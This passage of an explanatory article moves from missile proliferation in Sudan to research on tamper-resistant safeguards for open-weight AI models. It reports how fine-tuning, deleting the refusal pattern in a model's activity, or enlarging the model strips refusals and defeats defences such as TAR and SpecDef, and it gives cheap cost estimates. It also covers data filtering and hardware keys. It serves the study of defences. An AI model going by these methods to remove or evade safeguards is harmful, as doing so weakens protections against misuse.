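The FN-16s are harder to explain by looting. As of August 2023, only Cambodia, Cameroon and Pakistan were known to have imported them, so Schroeder thinks it highly likely that a state supplied them or helped supply them, but he could not establish which one. UN investigators found it credible that the United Arab Emirates had sent weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, through Chad, but the Emirates deny it. American officials cited reports that the Wagner Group, a Russian military company, had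 moved missiles through the Central African Republic, which Wagner's leader denied. None of the published claims included shipping papers or photographs of the missiles or crates.

Beyond Sudan, foreign governments remain the main source of advanced missiles for armed groups in the region. At least five of the seven models found there had never appeared outside government control before 2011, so these are not simply old stocks changing hands. The number of armed groups reported to have Chinese-designed missiles rose from three worldwide in the late 1990s to 14 in the Middle East and North Africa alone two decades later. Most of the 14 got them, directly or indirectly, from countries that had bought them legally.

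Destroying surplus can do little about this, because the missiles are neither old nor unwanted. Schroeder suggests that exporters approve new sales only after the buyer has disposed of its old stock, and that they count every exported missile each year by serial number. They could sell unstable countries vehicle-mounted systems instead, which are much harder to steal and hide. He still wants the launch controls that producers promised in 2003. The missiles from the Khartoum depot might have been unusable if their launch codes had been kept elsewhere, but this would not have prevented the use of FN-16s that a state had supplied along with their codes.

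All of this needs pressure on the states involved, and Schroeder found very little. He asked the US State Department what the outside backers of Sudan's warring parties were doing to stop the flow of missiles. The department replied in November 2024 that, apart from the extension of the UN arms embargo, it was "unaware of any efforts".

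## AI refusals trained to survive tampering

Governments could reduce the number of loose missiles by destroying them one at a time, but nobody can do that with a published AI model, because every download is another complete copy. Any protection an open-weight model has must be in the file when the developer releases it. Most models come with one such safeguard, refusal training, and researchers have spent several years trying to make it harder to remove.

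### Why an ordinary refusal is a thin safeguard

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so someone who wants the answers only has to undo that training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals. In each training step, software adjusts the model's weights slightly after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Building a large model can take hundreds of thousands of these steps.

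Research on models' internal activity helps explain why. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced refusals, to a first approximation, to a single pattern in that activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests. If refusals depend so heavily on one pattern, a small change can switch them off and leave nearly everything else intact.

Developers can also publish a separate filter that screens requests and answers, but the user decides whether to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) rules out access restrictions because anyone can get the weights. The remaining option is to build safeguards into the weights.

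### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced one of the best-known attempts at something sturdier, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, attacks it over and over during training, and each time adjusts the weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise this sum:

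$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here *a* is a simulated attack drawn from a set *A*, and *a*(θ) is the model after that attack. The first penalty, *L*<sub>harm</sub>, is low if the attacked model still performs badly at the harmful task. TAR averages this penalty over the simulated attacks, as shown by the 𝔼. The second penalty, *L*<sub>keep</sub>, is low if the model does its ordinary work as well as before. The two λs weight the penalties.

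In each round of training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to bring back the harmful behaviour. The developer then uses the result to change the starting weights so that the attack works less well. Tamirisa's team ran 750 rounds for a version that suppresses dangerous knowledge and 100 for a version that protects refusals. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the result of 64 steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack's total change to the weights as fixed.

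The second penalty counts errors in predicting ordinary text and any shift in the model's internal activity on harmless material. Without it, the developer could get a perfect score by filling the model file with random numbers, which would prevent misuse but also make the model useless.

The form of the first penalty also made a large difference. Rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain, with its guesses spread evenly over the possible answers, eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps. When the team instead rewarded a high error rate in the attacked model, the model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered.

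The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. With the version of TAR that suppresses knowledge, the model averaged 35 per cent on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. The undefended model scored about 70 per cent, and guessing would give 25. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67 to 55 per cent.

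The refusal version was much less effective. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model with ordinary refusals. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, which is a large loss for such a small gain.

### TAR resists only attacks like those it has seen

TAR's first penalty is an average over the attacks in the set *A*, so training doesn't push the weights to resist attacks outside the set. Resistance can still carry over to attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and it often did in the team's tests, many of which used settings that TAR had not trained on. But the team found that protection varied against some other kinds of fine-tuning.

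Tamirisa and colleagues expected later work to fix this easily, because they had managed to patch particular weaknesses. Those patches are less reassuring for an open-weight model, which developers can't keep patching after release as they can a closed one. They have to anticipate every kind of attack before release, while an attacker can study the file for as long as necessary and needs to find only one gap.

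Qi and colleagues compare this with how testers certify safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, and buyers know that. The team wanted developers of AI safeguards to be equally specific about the attacks they had tested.

### Outsiders repeated the tests and got different results

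Qi's team, from Princeton University and Google, examined TAR and an older defence called RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

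The outside team used the developers' released models and code, and repeated the developers' own attacks five times each with different random choices. The published results fell within the range the team found, so the developers had reported their tests correctly. But the defences did far worse against the most successful of the five runs. For RepNoise, at two of the attack settings, that run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. For TAR, the most successful run of each attack brought accuracy on biosecurity questions back above 60 per cent, close to the undefended level.

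An attacker with a model file can repeat an attack on fresh copies and keep the best result, so a safeguard that holds four times out of five has failed, even if its average score looks good. By contrast, a soldier with a captured missile may not get a second attempt before the aircraft is gone.

TAR's side effects were also larger than its developers had reported. The model often produced nonsense, which cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74 to 5 per cent, and it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Training against biological weapons had apparently damaged its ordinary refusals too, since it complied with 32 per cent of other kinds of harmful request on one test, up from 22 per cent.

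An earlier release of the model garbled its biology answers far less, but it retained much of the biosecurity knowledge, which the standard test had missed. It scored 25 per cent on that test in the standard question format and over 45 per cent when the testers changed the format, without tampering with the model. The developers fixed this in the next release, the one that struggled with basic biology.

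*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps it took to restore the suppressed knowledge. TAR lasted an average of 66 to 126 steps at four of the five attack settings, and held for all 510 steps at the slowest. RepNoise lasted 30 to 40 steps at the same four settings, so TAR held two to three times as long as RepNoise. That is a real improvement, but far short of 5,000 steps.

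Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Each step may use dozens of examples, so in some cases the gap is smaller than it looks. For TAR, though, both figures are in steps.

Few developers of leading open-weight models seem to check what their models can do after tampering. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

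### TamperBench tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models

Until recently, each defence came with its own tests, so nobody could compare the defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence such as TAR.

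Two of the nine attacks were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent users who weaken the refusals by accident. Six used harmful data in different ways. The last altered the model's internal activity while it was running, without changing its weights.

For each pairing of model and attack, the team ran an automated search of 40 trials to find the most damaging settings, for 7,560 trials in all. It then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability, measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 per cent. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but have become useless. When the team aimed only for harmfulness, for example, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

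All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One type of harmful fine-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. The other five types averaged between 0.76 and 0.82, so an attacker would not need to pick the best method to do well.

### What a harmfulness score of 0.74 means

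The score comes from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates each answer on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It doesn't check whether the answer is correct or whether anyone could use it to cause harm, so fluent but wrong instructions could score well. Partly helpful answers earn partial scores, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that 74 per cent of the answers were dangerous.

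Increases in a model's StrongREJECT score after tampering correlated only moderately with increases on three other tests of harmfulness, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. Some models also scored high before any tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64, so tampering added only 0.26 to reach its final score of 0.90.

Taking the highest score from hundreds of trials also picks up some lucky results, which probably makes the worst case look slightly worse than it is. But the average over all malicious attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so luck can explain only a little. TamperBench gives strong evidence that tampering removes refusals while leaving the model useful, but much weaker evidence about how much harm a tampered model could do, which depends mostly on the knowledge already in the model before tampering.

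Larger models were no safer in TamperBench's few tests of them. Under one type of harmful fine-tuning, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. TamperBench doesn't cover the best open-weight models, which are far larger still.

### The defences in TamperBench

TAR did better than the other four published defences, but mainly by damaging the model. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. Even before any attack, it cut the model's score on the general test from about 45 to 18 per cent. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

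Hossain's team also rebuilt seven defences, some newer than TAR, from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' general scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

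The team then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. The tuning sometimes helped considerably. With Booster, harmfulness on one Qwen model dropped from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model it dropped only to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every model with these defences still scored 0.82 or above.

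These defences can therefore protect a model from a careless user, or from someone whose training data happens to contain a few harmful examples. This is useful because fine-tuning on harmless data alone left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average score of 0.35. CRL, one of the published defences, reduced this to 0.26.

TamperBench mostly tests attacks that retrain the model. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning looked at tampering that needs no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard, and found large increases in harmful answers. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that attack success rates against defended models rose from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent. A defence that blocks only retraining leaves models open to these attacks, much as a missile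 lock that checks only the gripstock would leave the battery unchecked.

### Longer simulated attacks in 2026

If TAR fails because its simulated attacks are too short, developers could try simulating longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), a paper largely from Tsinghua University in Beijing, does this with a method called PATCHER.

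TAR runs a new simulated attack for each adjustment of the weights, which takes too much computation if every attack has hundreds of steps. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps and records the total change it made to the weights, δ. It then reuses δ for up to 1,000 adjustments, training the model to refuse with both its normal weights θ and the attacked weights θ + δ. It then runs a new attack, and the cycle repeats 15 times. The whole process takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

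The results depended heavily on the attacker's data. In the main tests, the attacker fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps. When the harmful examples came from the same collection used in PATCHER's training, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers to 18 per cent of requests, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. With a second collection, the figures were 37 and 70 per cent. With a third, they were 71 and 76 per cent, so PATCHER added almost no protection.

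Simulating even longer attacks didn't solve this. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks grew from 50 to 300 steps, then leveled off. The paper suggests that a longer simulated attack drifts further from the real one if the two use different data.

The paper's mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. It derives a two-part limit on how far PATCHER's training signal can stray from the ideal one. The first part shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one, but the second grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulation is. The derivation also assumes that the attacker uses the same data as the developer, which an attacker has no reason to do.

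All these figures come from PATCHER's own developers. They found that TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, with harmful answers to over 90 per cent of requests on the same test. That result may reflect how they set up a rival method as much as any weakness in TAR, and outsiders could find similar problems with PATCHER.

### Newer defences promise less

Several defences from the second half of 2026 make narrower claims, as Qi and colleagues had recommended. INSEP, from researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase, is meant to resist tampering that deletes the internal pattern behind refusals. It trains the model to show that pattern similarly for harmful and harmless requests while still refusing the harmful ones. The refusals then have to depend on something more complicated, so deleting the pattern no longer removes them.

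Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, using five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. INSEP ranked first on a combined score averaged across the models. They also checked that the answers were coherent, since a broken model can look safe because its answers are useless. But they didn't test harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. An attacker could still use it, so a developer would have to combine INSEP with another defence.

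*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) addresses harmful fine-tuning with a method called BECON. The paper acknowledges that BECON slows this training but doesn't prevent it, and that harmfulness rises again under longer or more aggressive attacks.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes that developers protect a small, safety-critical part of a model, for example by encrypting or freezing it, and leave the rest open to fine-tuning. Its threat model excludes attackers who remove, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. A determined attacker would probably start with that part, even if the paper is right about the resources required.

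*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a more unusual defence, which uses decoys to mislead the attacker. Its developers prepared 260 decoys and set up tests on models with up to 122 billion weights, much larger than those in most of this research. They also registered the rules for each measurement beforehand and first checked that the attack worked on the undefended model. These two practices would have prevented some of the confusion over earlier defences.

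### A limit on slowing down training

Rosati and colleagues give a reason why there may be a limit to how well this approach can work. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape where height represents error. Where the ground curves sharply, the software has to take small steps or it will overshoot. A developer who makes the landscape curve more sharply therefore slows any later training, including harmful training.

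The team used this principle to build a defence called SpecDef. It rearranges a model's weights so that the answers stay the same but the model becomes much harder to train further. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion weights, the change takes less than 15 seconds. SpecDef works well against someone who trains the model in the usual way and doesn't know the defence is there.

The same paper then proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef, along with a broad class of other defences that work by slowing training. The attacker can restore the normal speed by making the model proportionately larger, which is a minor inconvenience for anyone who can already run it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that defences against motivated attackers will have to work in some other way, although slowing training can still prevent accidents.

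### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Defenders of these safeguards can reply that no lock is perfect and that making attacks harder still deters less skilled users. Qi and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that current safeguards may make attacks harder for some attackers and that protection against accidental damage would also be progress. RAND's missile lock designs followed similar reasoning, since they were meant to stop armed groups but not national laboratories.

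So far, an attack costs little. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits the cost into the price of each training step and the number of steps needed. It estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, the several hundred steps that outsiders have found sufficient would cost less than $20. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that an attack of thousands of steps would cost tens of dollars and take a few minutes, though they add that finding suitable training data might be harder.

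Larger models cost more to train, but nobody knows whether they also need more steps. If the cost per step rises in proportion to size and the number of steps stays the same, 500 steps on a model 400 times larger would cost about $4,000. That might deter a curious amateur but not a funded group.

The more serious problem is that most users don't have to remove the refusals themselves, because they can download a version of the model that someone else has already modified to remove them.

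### One published success is enough

Suppose thieves steal 100 locked missiles, each with a 20 per cent chance of being unlocked (these numbers are invented). On average, about 20 will work, but the locks will still have prevented most of the possible misuse.

Suppose that 50 groups try to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Each has a 5 per cent chance of success, and any group that succeeds publishes the result. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, so there is about a 92 per cent chance that the stripped model becomes available to everyone.

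This calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. They may instead use the same methods and get stuck on the same obstacle, which would lower the chance that any of them succeeds. If they all succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 5 per cent. But groups could raise it by sharing partial results or trying again. The calculation also assumes that groups publish what they produce, and a criminal group might prefer to keep a stripped model to itself.

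The missile figure depends less on this assumption, because the average is 20 working missiles whether or not the locks fail independently. But if a single trick opens every lock of the same design, the likely outcomes are no working missiles or all 100, which is closer to the AI model's case.

Better protection also helps less with AI models than with missiles. If the manufacturer halves the chance of unlocking each missile to 10 per cent, the number of working missiles also halves, to 10. If the AI developer halves each group's chance to 2.5 per cent, the chance that a stripped model becomes public only falls from 92 to 72 per cent. To get it down to 10 per cent, the developer would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.2 per cent.

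*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal of embedding safeguards so deeply that removing them would take about as much effort as training the model again. Anyone able to do that could build an unrestricted model anyway, so the safeguard would no longer be the weak point. Today's defences are nowhere near that level, since they fail after a few hundred steps of further training.

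## AI models trained without the dangerous knowledge

Instead of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer can remove hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. Hossain and colleagues call this an "ignorance-based" approach. It is more like giving a missile a smaller warhead than fitting it with a lock, because it reduces the model's capabilities rather than restricting their use.

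Unlearning has a similar aim, but the developer starts with a model that already has the knowledge and trains it to do badly on hazardous subjects, as TAR did with biosecurity questions. The effect is shallow because, according to earlier research cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, so a little more training can bring them back.

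A model trained without any text about a subject has no hidden ability in that subject to restore. Someone who wants the ability has to train the model on the subject, which should take more data and training than restoring a hidden ability would.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training data

O'Brien's team came from the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text for comparison. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

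The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which an existing AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stayed in the training data. A small AI classifier could then check the rest for hazardous content, so that health advice mentioning pathogens would not be removed along with the dangerous material.

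The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training set and 9.4 per cent in the final stage, which uses more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0 per cent of documents there.

Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. That is cheap for a developer, but the filter has to catch hazardous documents before training, because the developer can't take them out of the finished model.

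### 10,000 steps of further training

The team measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves. Some are easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

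In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects.

Filtering was much harder to undo, however. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly wore away the effect of circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. After about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology text, the filtered models had improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with unlearning.

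The team tested general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, and found no loss of ability outside biology. They acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

These results are impressive compared with other safeguards, which a few hundred training steps can defeat, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the models' training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. They treat such a run as enough to reverse the filter, although the models hadn't fully caught up with unfiltered models by the end.

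O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They think the harder part may be getting the text to train on. The research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would need more expertise. But nobody knows how good the text has to be, and only one group has to assemble it if that group then publishes the retrained model.

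### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one.

Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. Models with this treatment often failed to answer even with the correct information in the prompt, but fine-tuning soon restored their ability. Combining the two methods protected better against several kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination worked when the testers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the correct information.

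The team also tried to make the correct facts harder to learn by adding documents with deliberate errors to the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because even incorrect biology made them more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

### Larger tests in 2026

Later researchers have confirmed that filtering works. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the filtered subject. Anthropic has also reported results similar to those of Deep Ignorance.

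Maiwald and colleagues measured how the difficulty of undoing the filter changes with a model's size. They used protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. The data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Such models are usually open-weight and much smaller than leading chatbots, so they are easier to retrain.

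Maiwald's team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data with those proteins filtered out. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models' predictions did. For other proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much.

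But in the basic test of predicting missing parts of a protein, most of the drop in performance was on human viruses that are not on the list of pathogens of concern. A developer therefore can't assume that a lower average score means less ability with the most dangerous viruses.

Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and took less than half a per cent of the computation used to train the model, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Between the two largest models, the cost grew roughly in line with the number of weights. If that held up to 3 trillion weights, the further training would cost about $50,000 to $80,000, which a funded group could afford, though this is a long extrapolation from protein models. The missing data is also less of an obstacle here than in Deep Ignorance,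 because biologists share protein sequences openly.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They removed medical text from the main training data and used some of it in occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the protein models, an $80 repair would cost $1,600. Stronger suppression also reduced performance somewhat on the subjects the model was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved as models grew.

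### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and measured how dangerous the model could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who had technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a similar model from scratch.

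The team worked with the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights. They trained one version to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They trained another to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. They trained a third on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

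In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It roughly matched o3 on four outside tests. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, mostly by small margins, but the comparison probably exaggerates its lead because OpenAI had not retrained the others in the same way. In hacking, it never beat o3, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

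Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but did not assess whether the release was a good idea.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. This seems to have made little difference. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on all of that data.

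That is hard to reconcile with Deep Ignorance, as O'Brien has acknowledged. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the same fact often appears in several documents, so halving a dataset leaves many facts in place. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien's team trained models that differed only in their data.

### Stronger open models since gpt-oss

OpenAI's conclusion depended on what else was available in August 2025. As a precaution, the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" risk in biology. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months in biology too, they would have reached that level by mid-2026.

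The change is easier to document in hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. Forkast reports that the model scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 per cent for an earlier open-weight model, and that its safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights four days later.

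In October Moonshot announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7 per cent on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 2025 OpenAI could say that every model it had evaluated was well below "High" in cybersecurity, but that is little reassurance now about an open model that competes with the best closed ones at programming.

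Wallace and colleagues had warned that judging each release only by what it adds could let a series of open models reach a dangerous level in small steps. Moonshot now says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because closed models keep advancing that frontier, this rule lets each new open model be more dangerous than the last.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

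Moonshot also removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, better than its predecessor. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent, failing half as often.

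The filter also came late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. K3's weights had been public since July, so anyone could build on K3 instead.

Even an early filter could not easily separate hacking from programming. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to find it and understand what it allows, which is much of what an attacker needs to know. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the rest of what an attacker needs is mostly general competence. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was usually because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily or gave up too early. Any developer of a coding assistant is trying to fix those faults, and filtering out hacking documents would not prevent that.

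Hazardous biology depends more on precise facts than general tendencies such as rudeness do, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that these facts come from a small share of the training documents. They suspect that filtering works for such knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model can learn rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text, but it is unlikely to learn a specialised laboratory result from text on other subjects. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers.

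In an online discussion of Deep Ignorance, one reader wondered about leaving out programming, but doubted this was realistic because coding is one of the main reasons companies build these models. O'Brien replied that removing only the offensive skills was "plausibly difficult", but that biology had once looked difficult too. Moonshot's result is an early sign that hacking skills are harder to remove than biology knowledge.

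### Reasoning, search and the authors' second thoughts

Another reader of Deep Ignorance objected that a clever enough model could work out the missing facts from general science. The developer could prevent this only by removing much of the physics and chemistry from the training data or by weakening the model's reasoning, and either change would make the model far less useful.

Deep Ignorance can't settle this, because its models could hardly rediscover anything. They were small and had no training as assistants, and the team stopped improving them once the unfiltered one got half the questions right on the standard biology test. Today's best models can produce new results in science and mathematics, so the objection is stronger now than it was in 2025. It applies less to facts that someone can learn only by experiment, such as which of many similar laboratory methods works.

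Search is a simpler way to fill the gap. OpenAI attributed most of the gains in its biology version of gpt-oss to removing its refusals and giving it a web browser. But O'Brien's team argued in 2025 that if the information is easy to find, a person can look it up without the model, so the model adds little.

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper was more cautious, describing 10,000 steps of further training as "not a very large amount".

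By autumn 2026 O'Brien had changed position. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had given "a too rosy picture" and said that filtering alone was insufficient for open-weight models. The argument about search was based on a chatbot that only answers questions. O'Brien now uses a group of AI agents to run experiments around the clock and finds them very helpful despite already knowing how to code. A model that can find a document, understand it and carry out the work may be far more useful to an attacker than the document alone.

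O'Brien also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and called Moonshot's results weak. One reader replied that developers who filter for publicity tend to release inferior models anyway. O'Brien doubted this because K3.1 Pro scores close to the best closed models.

O'Brien still expects aggressive filtering to help for a time. A lasting safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the hazardous material later and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. DETER aims to prevent the learning, and circuit breaking disrupts the reasoning only until someone fine-tunes the model. O'Brien thinks further progress depends more on new science than on scaling up known techniques, and that open-weight developers have barely begun to invest in that science.

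## Hardware keys for AI models and chips

Refusal training and data filtering both leave the model in a file that anyone can retrain. Hardware could limit this in two ways. A developer could encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved chips, so that any copy of the file would be useless on other hardware. Or a chip maker could lock the chip itself, so that it stops working in the wrong country or without a current licence. This would restrict every model run or trained on that chip.

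### How a chip would get the key to an encrypted model

The developer first encrypts the weights with a key, which is a long random number. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for phones and similar devices, each model has its own 256-bit key. A key that long has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many for anyone to try. The developer can then publish the encrypted file, because it is meaningless without the key.

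The next step, attestation, proves what the chip is and what it is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report on its hardware and software. The report contains a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. In the design described in *Attestable Audit* (2026), it also contains a fingerprint of the weights, so whoever checks the report knows which model is loaded. Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) can run models in this protected way.

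The chip sends its report to a key server that the developer controls. The server compares the report with a list of approved chips and programs. If everything matches, it sends the model's key, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. Tessera bundles the key with the fingerprint of one approved app, and the chip releases the key only to that app. Someone who copies both the weights and the key message to another device still can't run the model.

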